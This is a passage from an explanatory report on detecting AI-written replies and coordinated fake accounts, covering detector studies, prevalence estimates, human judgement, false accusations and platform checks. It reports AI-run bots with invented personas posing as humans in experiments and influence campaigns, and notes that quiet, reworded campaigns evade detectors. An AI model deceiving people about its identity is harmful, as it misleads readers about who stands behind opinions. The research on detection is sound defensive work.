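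To find it, a program can compare posts by meaning, as the TBTrackerX researchers did with replies. Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted a match whenever two channels published posts with a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 is identical, within six hours of each other. Busy channels collect many matches by accident, so the researchers adjusted for volume:

strength of link between A and B = matches ÷ √(A's posts × B's posts)

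If two channels have 50 and 200 posts and ten matches between them, their link is 10 ÷ √(50 × 200), or 0.1. Two large news channels with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches have a weaker link, 0.05. A channel's suspicion score is the sum of its five strongest links.

The researchers tested this on 195 real public channels that had posted about the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, which mostly published ordinary posts and occasionally promoted a fictional story. When each invented channel promoted the story four times a day, the detector separated them from the real ones with an AUC of 1.00, even if half wrote in Russian and half in English. Detectors based on older signals found only the campaigns that showed those signals. A search for identical text was perfect on copied posts but no better than guessing on reworded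 ones. The timing detector had an AUC of at least 0.95 on tightly synchronised campaigns but about 0.5 on the others.

Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. When each channel promoted a vaguer story once a day in its own voice, the AUC of the meaning-based detector fell to 0.87. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 real ones, an investigator would get a list of about 40 channels, about 32 of them real.

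Those 32 would come disproportionately from certain kinds of channel. The detector flagged nearly a third of the channels that aggregate open-source intelligence, many of which relay the same news agencies, and 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, but none of the eight Israeli channels. With so few Israeli channels in the data, the exact rates mean little. Still, a platform that acted on such a list would punish some political communities more than others for repeating their usual sources.

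Similarity between accounts calls for more caution in replies than in Telegram channels, which broadcast to subscribers. Similar meaning is normal among replies to one post, as it was among the freelancers in TBTrackerX. Similarity becomes suspicious when the same ten accounts keep agreeing with one another under 20 unrelated posts.

### Adding up weak scores

A text detector that is unreliable on single messages can still reveal a burst of artificial ones when its scores are combined, for example by averaging over one account's replies. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, adds up the scores by time, by user and by topic. Grimme placed messages written by a GPT model in streams of real ones and compared several detectors. One based on RoBERTa did best, and adding up its scores revealed clear patterns from the artificial campaigns.

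Unreliable detectors can still expose a campaign if enough machine-written posts appear at the same time, as *Lost in Transformation* (Grimme, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) concluded from an earlier test. Suppose people write 1,000 posts an hour on some topic, and a poor detector flags 10% of human posts and 30% of machine-written ones. In an ordinary hour it flags about 100 posts, and chance alone seldom pushes the number above 120. If a campaign adds 200 machine-written posts in one hour, the detector flags about 160. Most of those flags are still wrong, but the jump is obvious. The same 200 posts spread over a whole day would add only two or three flags an hour, too few to notice.

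Grimme also applied the method to social media data from the 2024 US presidential election and found a growing amount of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. This is weaker evidence than the controlled tests, because nobody knows which of the real messages a machine wrote. In the invented example, if the detector wrongly flagged 16% of human posts in an hour instead of 10%, it would also produce 160 flags without any campaign. This could happen on election night, when thousands of people post the same stock congratulations. The growth in AI-generated content also includes posts that real supporters had a model polish. Grimme's three views help with the false flags, since a crowd reacting to news should consist of many users who each post a little, while a campaign is more likely to involve a few accounts that the detector flags repeatedly.

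### The quality of test data

Researchers can only measure a detector's accuracy on accounts already labelled as bot or human, and the way those accounts were collected can reveal the label. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues at MIT (2023) showed how serious this problem was for the earlier generation of Twitter bots. They took 11 widely used datasets and replaced the sophisticated detection programs with a few yes-or-no questions.

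On one of the most popular datasets, from 2017, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" gave 98% accuracy, because the human accounts came from an earlier project about natural disasters. On another, from 2020, checking for a verified badge gave 82%, only five points below the best published program. The dataset's creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. Katyal's data, in which 46% of the humans have badges, may have a similar weakness.

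Hays and colleagues then trained a classifier on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for ten datasets. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of bots and the percentage of humans identified correctly, on which guessing scores 50%. The classifier scored between 52% and 62% on seven of the ten. The three better results came from datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. Merging more datasets of this kind would not help much, because the classifier mainly learns how each one was collected.

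BotSim-24 avoids uncertain labels because its creators made the bots themselves. But their simulation determined how the bots behave, so a detector may learn to recognise the simulation. A detector using only profile data classified 99% of the accounts correctly, which suggests that the invented profiles differ from real ones in some simple way. Ng and Carley also found large differences between their own simulated accounts and real bots.

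Simulation can also make detection look harder than it is. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran their campaigns inside the simulated Telegram, the meaning-based detector's AUC fell to about 0.6, even on a type of campaign it had identified perfectly among real channels. The main reason was that the same model wrote for all the innocent channels in reaction to the same news, so their typical suspicion score was about 40 times that of real channels. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the earlier test, which diluted the signal. Real platforms may come to resemble the simulation as more people let models write their posts.

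Fox8-23 contains real bots run by a language model, but they all belonged to one careless operator in 2023. Operators also change their methods in response to detectors, so results on old accounts tend to overstate how well a detector will work on new ones.

### How common fake replies are

Twitter gave the best-known estimate of its bots while Elon Musk was negotiating to buy the company. It stated that bots made up less than 5% of the users it could earn money from, and Musk said the share was much higher, as Hays and colleagues recount. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behaved like bots.

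The most striking recent figure comes from Cyabra, a company that sells the detection of fake accounts. It examined conversations on X about Georgia's 2026 race for governor and said that in some periods, including debate week, as many as one reply in four came from accounts it classified as inauthentic, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026). Published estimates of how common fake accounts and replies are differ in what they count:

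| Estimate | What it counts | How | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, during the Musk negotiations | Users it could earn money from | Internal checks | Under 5% |
| 2017 study | Active Twitter accounts | Bot-like behaviour | 9% to 15% |
| Ng and Carley | Users in seven sets of Twitter data | A bot-labelling program | 20% on average, 43% around US elections |
| Illingworth | Commenters on one newsletter | Canary traps and conversation | 0.8% |
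| Cyabra | Replies on X about one election | The company's classification of accounts | Up to 25% |

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Four of them measure accounts and Cyabra's measures replies, and bots may reply more than people do. If 5% of accounts are fake and each posts five times as many replies as a real one, the fake accounts write 21% of all replies. Twitter's figure also excluded users who brought in no money, and Illingworth's came from a newsletter whose readers had little reason to run political bots. Cyabra's came from election threads, which attract bot operators, so it is weak evidence about replies on non-political topics such as cooking.

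"As many as" also describes a peak, not an average. Cyabra reported that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of one another in the same conversations, but thousands of real viewers do that too during a debate. The company did not establish who ran the accounts or why they attacked both candidates. Cyabra sells detection, so it benefits when the problem looks large. That is a reason to ask for the error rates behind the figure, though not evidence that the figure is wrong.

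With those rates, anyone can correct the figure. The flagged replies consist of fake ones that the detector caught and genuine ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose, for illustration, that Cyabra's method detects 80% of fake replies and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. If it flags 25% of all replies, the true share of fakes would be (25% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%), or 21%. Out of 1,000 replies, 214 would be fake, and the method would correctly flag 171 of them and wrongly flag 79 genuine ones. The total of 250 flags would be fairly close to the true number of fakes because the 43 missed fakes partly offset the 79 false flags, but nearly a third of the flags would be wrong.

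The result depends heavily on the assumed rates:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True share when 25% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 27% |
| 80% | 10% | 21% |
| 80% | 20% | 8% |
| 80% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 38% |

A method that wrongly flags a quarter of genuine replies would put the share of fake replies at one in four even if every reply were genuine. Correcting the estimate for the method's error rates works only if those rates hold for the replies being studied. Error rates from a benchmark that a classifier can solve by looking for the word "earthquake" would give a precise but meaningless estimate.

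Changes over time can be easier to estimate than levels. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) ran the Pangram detector on campaigns' own material, with the aim of comparing periods, types of candidate and states, not of reaching a verdict on each document. That material isn't fake, since the campaigns publish it under their own names, but the approach would suit replies as well. If the error rates stay constant, the false positives cancel out, and

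change in true share = change in flagged share ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the flagged share of replies rose from 15% to 25% in debate week, a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% would imply that the true share of fake replies rose from 7% to 21%, or 14 percentage points. But debates also bring in people who rarely post and have few followers, and their accounts look more like bots. If that raised the false-positive rate to 15% for the week, the true share would have reached only 15%, an increase of about eight points.

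## How people and platforms judge suspected accounts

An estimate for a whole site can be roughly right despite many wrong flags, because missed fakes and false alarms partly cancel out. A wrong judgment about a single account, however, either leaves a sockpuppet in place or causes a real person to lose an account or a reputation. Readers judge accounts informally, by ignoring or accusing strangers. Platforms suspend accounts, ask account holders to prove that they are human or, in Substack's case, give readers a detector.

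### How well people spot a bot

In the University of Notre Dame study *AI Among Us* (2024), people and bots discussed politics on a private server running Mastodon, free software for social networks, in three rounds of four days each. The bots ran on a different model in each round (GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat and Claude 2) and used ten personas, each with its own profile and views on world politics. The participants knew that some accounts were bots, and after each round they said which ones they suspected. They were wrong 58% of the time.

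Whether being right 42% of the time is worse than chance depends on the scoring. If the participants labelled every account, someone who gave them all the more common label would have been right at least half the time. If they only named suspects, and one account in ten was a bot, 42% would be far better than chance. The choice of model made little or no difference, although Paul Brenner, the senior researcher, had expected the smaller Llama to be weaker. Two of the personas that people detected least were women who spread political opinions, and the researchers had described them as organised and capable of strategic thinking. Developers have replaced all three models several times since, so the 58% error rate describes older models.

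In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) used a design that is easier to interpret and registered their hypotheses in advance. They took real Reddit discussions and had a model generate artificial ones under the same posts, with the same number of comments and the same structure. Participants saw a real and an artificial discussion side by side and picked the one they thought was human. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,205 choices by 203 people.

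The participants chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better against OpenAI's GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta (56%). Bouleimen and colleagues suggest this is because OpenAI tuned GPT-4o into a polished assistant, while Llama's training probably included more social media text. In an earlier GPT-3 experiment that they cite, participants were right 59% of the time, but the human discussions came from paid workers, not Reddit users.

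The researchers note that people mistook the machine for a human in 39% of cases, more than the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. In Turing's version, however, the judge can question the machine, whereas these participants could only read. Both models received only a brief instruction to behave like Reddit users, with no personas, though Pagan and colleagues found that a description of the user hardly helps a model pass as human.

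The AUC is the probability of picking the human text out of a pair, so the judges' 61% correct corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.61. That is slightly below the 0.65 to 0.68 that training-free detectors scored on single Reddit and Telegram messages, even though the judges saw whole discussions. Under the same normal-curve assumption as before, a reader with an AUC of 0.61 who wrongly suspects 5% of human writers would catch about 11% of machine-written texts. If one text in ten is machine-written, about four in five of the texts that reader suspects would be human-written.

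Longer discussions didn't reliably make the task easier, although Bouleimen and colleagues had expected them to. Success peaked at eight comments and fell back towards chance at sixteen, and only the eight-comment result differed significantly from the single-comment result. A detector that averages its scores improves with almost every extra message, but a person may tire or lose track of the discussion.

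The researchers then asked participants how they had recognised the AI, and analysed the answers of the 58 who had been right at least 80% of the time. Of these answers, 82.5% mentioned style, most often a lack of sarcasm, irony or humour, and 49.1% mentioned content, including excessive agreement and needless explanation. Some said that the AI's comments were longer, although the models had been instructed to match the human word counts. Replies that didn't suit their context were a separate category, but not one of the most common.

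These 58 people may not have been especially good judges. Each of the 203 participants saw about six pairs, and if everyone had the same 61% chance of being right on every pair, about 51 would still have got at least five out of six right. The 58 people's answers are therefore better evidence of what people look for than of what works. Some of these cues have better support, because Pagan and colleagues measured differences in toxicity and emotion.

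*User Strategies for Social Bot Detection* (Tekin, Gough and Toumazatos, 2024), a University of Maryland course project, reports interviews with five students about how they recognise bots. Four said they would look for unnatural language in a reply, and three would check the profile. The students distrusted very basic usernames, blurry profile photos, new accounts, advertisements and posts without emotion. They also meant different things by "bot", from any AI account to scammers and fake profiles. Five students who all mainly used Instagram can't represent the public, and their cues can become outdated, as lists of telltale words do.

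The students felt more confident about judging an account when they could talk to it. Tekin and colleagues didn't test whether this confidence was justified. The Notre Dame participants could talk to the bots for four days at a time, and most of their judgements were still wrong.

Asking several people can help, but only if they make different mistakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examined r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people judge whether pictures and other media were made by AI. On 205 posts with a known answer, individual commenters who gave reasons were right 66% of the time. Always answering "real" would have scored 69%, and the commenters did worse because they called too many real items AI. When at least four of them gave a verdict (27 posts), the majority was right 85% of the time. With exactly three (20 posts), where two people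 who share a bias can outvote the third, the majority was right only 45% of the time, and nine of its 11 mistakes were real items that it called AI. These samples are small, and judging pictures differs from judging replies, but the results suggest that an accusation isn't reliable just because a few people agree on it.

### False accusations

*That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) examines what happens when readers voice their suspicions, using 25 million comments posted between 2023 and 2026 on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A language model judged 7,500 sampled accusations of AI use, and the researchers classified 300 confirmed ones by what the accuser was doing, such as mocking the writer or policing the forum.

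On both sites, the share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold, and 94% of those insults are now "AI slop". As a placebo, the researchers also tracked older words for fakery, such as "shill" and "astroturf". If people had simply become more suspicious of everyone, those words should have become more common too, but they didn't. Accusers also moved from mockery towards gatekeeping (deciding who belongs in the discussion) and protest about AI in general.

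Miklian and Katsos then compared comments that had drawn an accusation with matched comments that had not. Some features of prose statistically distinguish AI text from human text, but they did not predict which human-written comments drew accusations.

An accusation that is equally likely whether or not a machine wrote the text has a weight of 1, meaning it doesn't change the odds. If 10% of comments were machine-written, nine in ten such accusations would be made against people. The study doesn't show that accusations are quite this uninformative, because it compares which human comments attract them, which is little guide to how often people correctly accuse machine-written ones. Some accusers may also rely on evidence outside the wording, such as a reply that arrived in four seconds or ignored the video. Miklian and Katsos conclude that better detectors won't settle these disputes, because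 the accusations increasingly serve to mark who belongs. That is plausible for accusations meant as insults, but less so for those from readers who sincerely want to know and have no good way to find out.

Readers who suspect that a model wrote a book are often disappointed with it too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines reviews in online marketplaces, including 38 that raise the possibility of AI authorship. Those 38 contain seven mentions of wasted money or time, seven of fluff, filler or slop, and six of shallow, generic or vague writing. Only one review makes a claim that a reader could check, that the author doesn't exist. Models may have written some of the bad books, but people wrote plenty of shallow ones before 2022.

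Readers can judge a text to be machine-written because they expect it to be. The newsletter Tech Trenches describes a client who dismissed every sample from a text-generating system as slop. The developers then sent the client one of its own articles, which its staff had written before such systems existed, and the client dismissed that too. The newsletter acknowledges that this is only one client and one article. It also describes a larger experiment, in which Haoran Chu and colleagues showed invented college applications to 644 people in the United States. Participants were more likely to suspect international students of using AI, especially when their writing had features that sound machine-made. When participants believed that AI had written an application, they rated the applicant lower on competence, sociability and morality.

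WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* reports that people suspected of using AI have fallen out with friends, faced discipline as students and received death threats, and that at least one writer has apparently sued an accuser. Some of the accused had used AI. Neither the accuser nor the accused can usually prove whether AI wrote a 15-word reply.

### What platforms remove

Platforms hold evidence that accusers lack, such as login patterns and device records, but they publish little of it. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. In a statement quoted at length in *X reveals it uncovered a Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts* (Mark, 2026), X said that 200 of the accounts had posted in ways that could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy. These 200 accounts claimed that data centres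 were raising household electricity bills, and some posted AI-generated cartoons of operators getting rich at the public's expense.

The 200 accounts are 0.1% of the network. X didn't say what the other 199,800 were doing or list any accounts, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (2026). It published some sample posts, and their illustrations also appear in the report on data-centre comments that OpenAI had released in June. X says it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, but DiResta notes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X only implied it had removed this network.

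DiResta, who analysed such removals at the Stanford Internet Observatory, asks how much attention the accounts received. She cites Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who reconstructed part of the activity and found essentially no audience. Twitter used to give outsiders the data to answer this question. In October 2022, it released posts from six networks that it had linked to China and Iran and that had targeted that year's US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes, though the most successful tweet drew more than 31,000 engagements.

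Without such data, people can use the large number for their own purposes. DiResta reports that politicians were already describing 200 accounts in a larger network as 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres. Many Americans oppose data centres for reasons of their own, and the figure makes it easier to dismiss them as bots. DiResta compares this with the way some on the left blamed "Russian bots" after 2016. DiResta has a professional interest in platforms sharing data with researchers, but the questions about the other 199,800 accounts are still reasonable.

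Sunil (2026) reports in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* that in October X suspended another 13,000 accounts it linked to Iran, China and Russia. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Neither count measures how many fake accounts remain. A site that removes 100,000 a day may be catching nearly all of them or a small fraction, and the number also rises when operators create more.

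Outsiders who buy fake engagement know how much of it is fake, so they can measure the share that a platform misses. NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, does this in its *Social Media Manipulation* experiments. X and the Russian network VKontakte removed a higher share of the fake accounts than other platforms, while Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share. X and YouTube removed the most fake engagement, while Facebook, VKontakte, Instagram and TikTok left most of it in place. The researchers also paid €252 for fake activity on advertisements, including 17,442 comments, so each comment cost less than 1.5 cents. These experiments are better evidence than a platform's own totals, but they measure the cheap, ready-made activity that anyone can buy, not a patient operation with its own accounts.

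### Checks that a person holds the account

Some platforms now ask suspicious accounts to show that a person runs them. Reddit announced such checks on 25 March 2026, the same month that its smaller competitor Digg shut down after failing to contain bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. Signals such as posting speed trigger the request. Reddit says that most users will never see a request and that it may restrict accounts that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Permitted bots receive an "[App]" label. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, says the company wants to confirm that a person exists without learning who it is. It prefers outside tools that keep the check separate from Reddit, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*.

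The methods that Reddit has named establish different things:

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey (a login key on a phone, computer or security device) | A person probably performed a physical action | Whether the same person holds other accounts |
| Biometric service such as World ID, which scans faces or eyes | A separate individual holds the account | Who writes the replies |
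| Government ID, only where the law requires it | The holder's legal identity | Who writes the replies |

A passkey would stop an unattended program, but it wouldn't expose one person behind 20 accounts, which is the usual arrangement for sockpuppets. A service that recognises individuals would make that harder, but it requires a scan that many people don't want to give. Huffman favours this kind of service, provided that account information, usage data and identity are always kept separate, and calls government ID the least secure and least private option. Like X's selfie check, none of these methods shows that the account holder wrote the replies. A person read every AI comment from the Zurich accounts on r/changemyview, and could also have passed a passkey check.

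Reddit's users worried mainly about innocent people. PPC Land quotes one who lost her Instagram account after Instagram wrongly classed it as automated, and who couldn't recover it even by sending videos of herself. Others feared that opponents would report accounts with unpopular opinions to trigger checks on them. Reddit intends to count informal comments that call an account a bot as one of its signals, but Miklian and Katsos's findings are a reason to give such comments little weight. If accusations don't correlate with the features of AI text, Reddit will check many people whom others merely dislike. A five-second check does an innocent user little harm, but a face scan required to avoid suspension does much more.

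In October, Reddit went further and said it would require everyone to log in to read the site, partly to reduce automated traffic and unauthorised copying (Slashdot, *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In*, 2026). The requirement affects programs that read Reddit anonymously, such as those that search it for keywords, more than accounts that already log in to post.

### Substack's detector

Since 21 July 2026, Substack readers have been able to scan a post, note, comment or reply with Pangram's detector, which estimates how much of the text involved AI. Only the person who runs the scan sees the result. Racket News' *On Substack's New AI-Spotting Tool* quotes the announcement that the tool works only on text longer than 100 words published from that day on. Writers can scan their own drafts, add a statement about how they work, report a result they think is wrong, or switch off scanning for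 a post. If they switch it off, readers see a notice that scanning is unavailable.

The 100-word minimum is sensible because detectors are less accurate on short texts, but it excludes most replies. All five replies to the video of the flooded tent are far too short, as were most comments in the "High Five" operation, which had ten words or fewer. A generic summary that a bot leaves under an essay may be long enough. So the tool mainly covers people who write at length, who also have the most to lose from a false result.

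Critics first question what the percentage means. According to Tech Trenches, Pangram co-founder Max Spero said that the company's detector judges text in segments of about 150 to 350 words. If a model wrote 50 words of a 200-word segment, the detector may classify the whole segment as AI, so a result of 54% doesn't mean that a model wrote 54% of the words. The writer Freddie deBoer also got contradictory results from one old essay. The detector classed all 5,000 words as entirely human, but classed a 300-word extract, submitted alone, as entirely AI.

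helmur, in *I Analyzed 693 Comments on Substack's AI Detection Post*, used AI to classify the responses to a follow-up post by Substack. All 20 of the most-liked comments were critical. In 27 comments, writers described their own tests of a detector, and 13 commenters said that a detector had flagged text from before generative AI, such as blog posts from 2013. One writer reported that changing a colon to a semicolon turned an essay from AI to 100% human, and that changing it back reversed the result. Another 26 comments came from disabled, neurodivergent, dyslexic or non-native writers, who mostly argued that detection penalises anyone who writes with assistance. Those 26 had 33 likes between them.

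Such comments can't establish an error rate, because people whose results were correct had little reason to write, and some commenters used other detectors. One commenter defended Pangram by citing its claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 13 false results would be unsurprising if writers had run 130,000 scans, but strong evidence against the claim if they had run 1,000. A score that flips on one punctuation mark, as in the colon example, is a poor basis for judging anyone, however rare such cases are.

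A limit also applies to any detector that sees one text and nothing else. Tech Trenches cites a 2026 preprint by Nathan Garland, who argues that a useful detection rate forces some rate of false accusation. A standard form of this limit is

detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ 1 − overlap

where the overlap is 0 if people and models never write the same texts and 1 if they write the same ones equally often. With an overlap of 30%, a detector that catches 80% of machine text must also flag at least 10% of human text. For "So true, well said", the overlap is close to complete. Long essays overlap much less, which is how the best commercial detectors can be so accurate on them. Evidence from outside the text, such as the post above a reply or the account's history, reduces the overlap too, and Substack's tool uses neither.

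Readers see the scan's score before anyone has checked it. Spero has compared its false positives with those of airport scanners, but Tech Trenches objects that at an airport somebody opens the bag before anything happens to the traveller. helmur found a novelist who had delayed publication for fear of the scan, and a commenter who said that switching it off now looks like a confession. 404 Media reported that Illingworth complained of a witch hunt, saying that Substack now has a machine decide whether a human is present.

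### Who wrote a reply, or whether it adds anything

Substack looks at who wrote a text, and Reddit at who holds an account. A site could instead judge only whether a reply contributes something.

The argument for asking who wrote a text is based on trust. Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, argued that readers lose trust in authorship when they have to wonder whether a text is real, and that this threatens the income of writers, including those who use AI thoughtfully (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*). hybridhorizons argues in *The Wrong Seam* that reading is an exchange of attention, which suffers when feeds fill with sentences that nobody stands behind. Nikita Bier gave a similar reason for X's July removals, calling the site's core value "an authentic pulse on humanity", according to The News International. On that view, even a well-written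 reply from a program misleads people who came to find out what others think.

A reply such as "This boiler has lasted me twelve years" is useful only if it comes from a real person who owned the boiler, and readers can't tell that from the sentence alone.

Judging quality requires no detector, doesn't penalise someone who had a model translate a good point, and applies equally to a human who posts "Great post!" under 50 essays. Huffman applies this approach to AI-written text, which Reddit allows unless a community forbids it, and says that "before there was AI slop, there was slop." He relies on votes and volunteer moderators to push poor contributions out of sight.

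Judging replies by their substance takes a lot of labour. Data & Society, a research institute, describes the same choice at arXiv, a site where scientists share papers before peer review. It considers it healthy to scrutinize the substance of an argument rather than its surface fluency, but observes that this gives arXiv's moderators more work. On a social network, reading a million replies a day at 20 seconds each would take about 5,600 hours each day. Voting spreads that work over many readers, but an operator who controls accounts can vote with them too.

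A quality test also lets in the most capable deceivers. The Zurich comments did well on r/changemyview's own measure even though their authors were invented, and Mollick's knowledgeable "slop accounts" would also pass. An authorship test may instead flag an honest person who had help with their English and clear a paid worker who types every word.

The better test for a reply therefore depends on what its readers have to rely on. They can check an argument or a correction themselves, as the audience could in the debate that Overdorf and Schwartz imagine one person staging. A recommendation, a personal story or an appearance of wide support depends on separate people being behind the accounts, even if a model polished every sentence. Reddit's rules partly follow this division, since the company checks whether a person is behind an account and lets each community decide about AI text. But a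 passkey can't show that 50 accounts recommending the same dentist belong to 50 patients, so links between the accounts remain better evidence for judging such replies.
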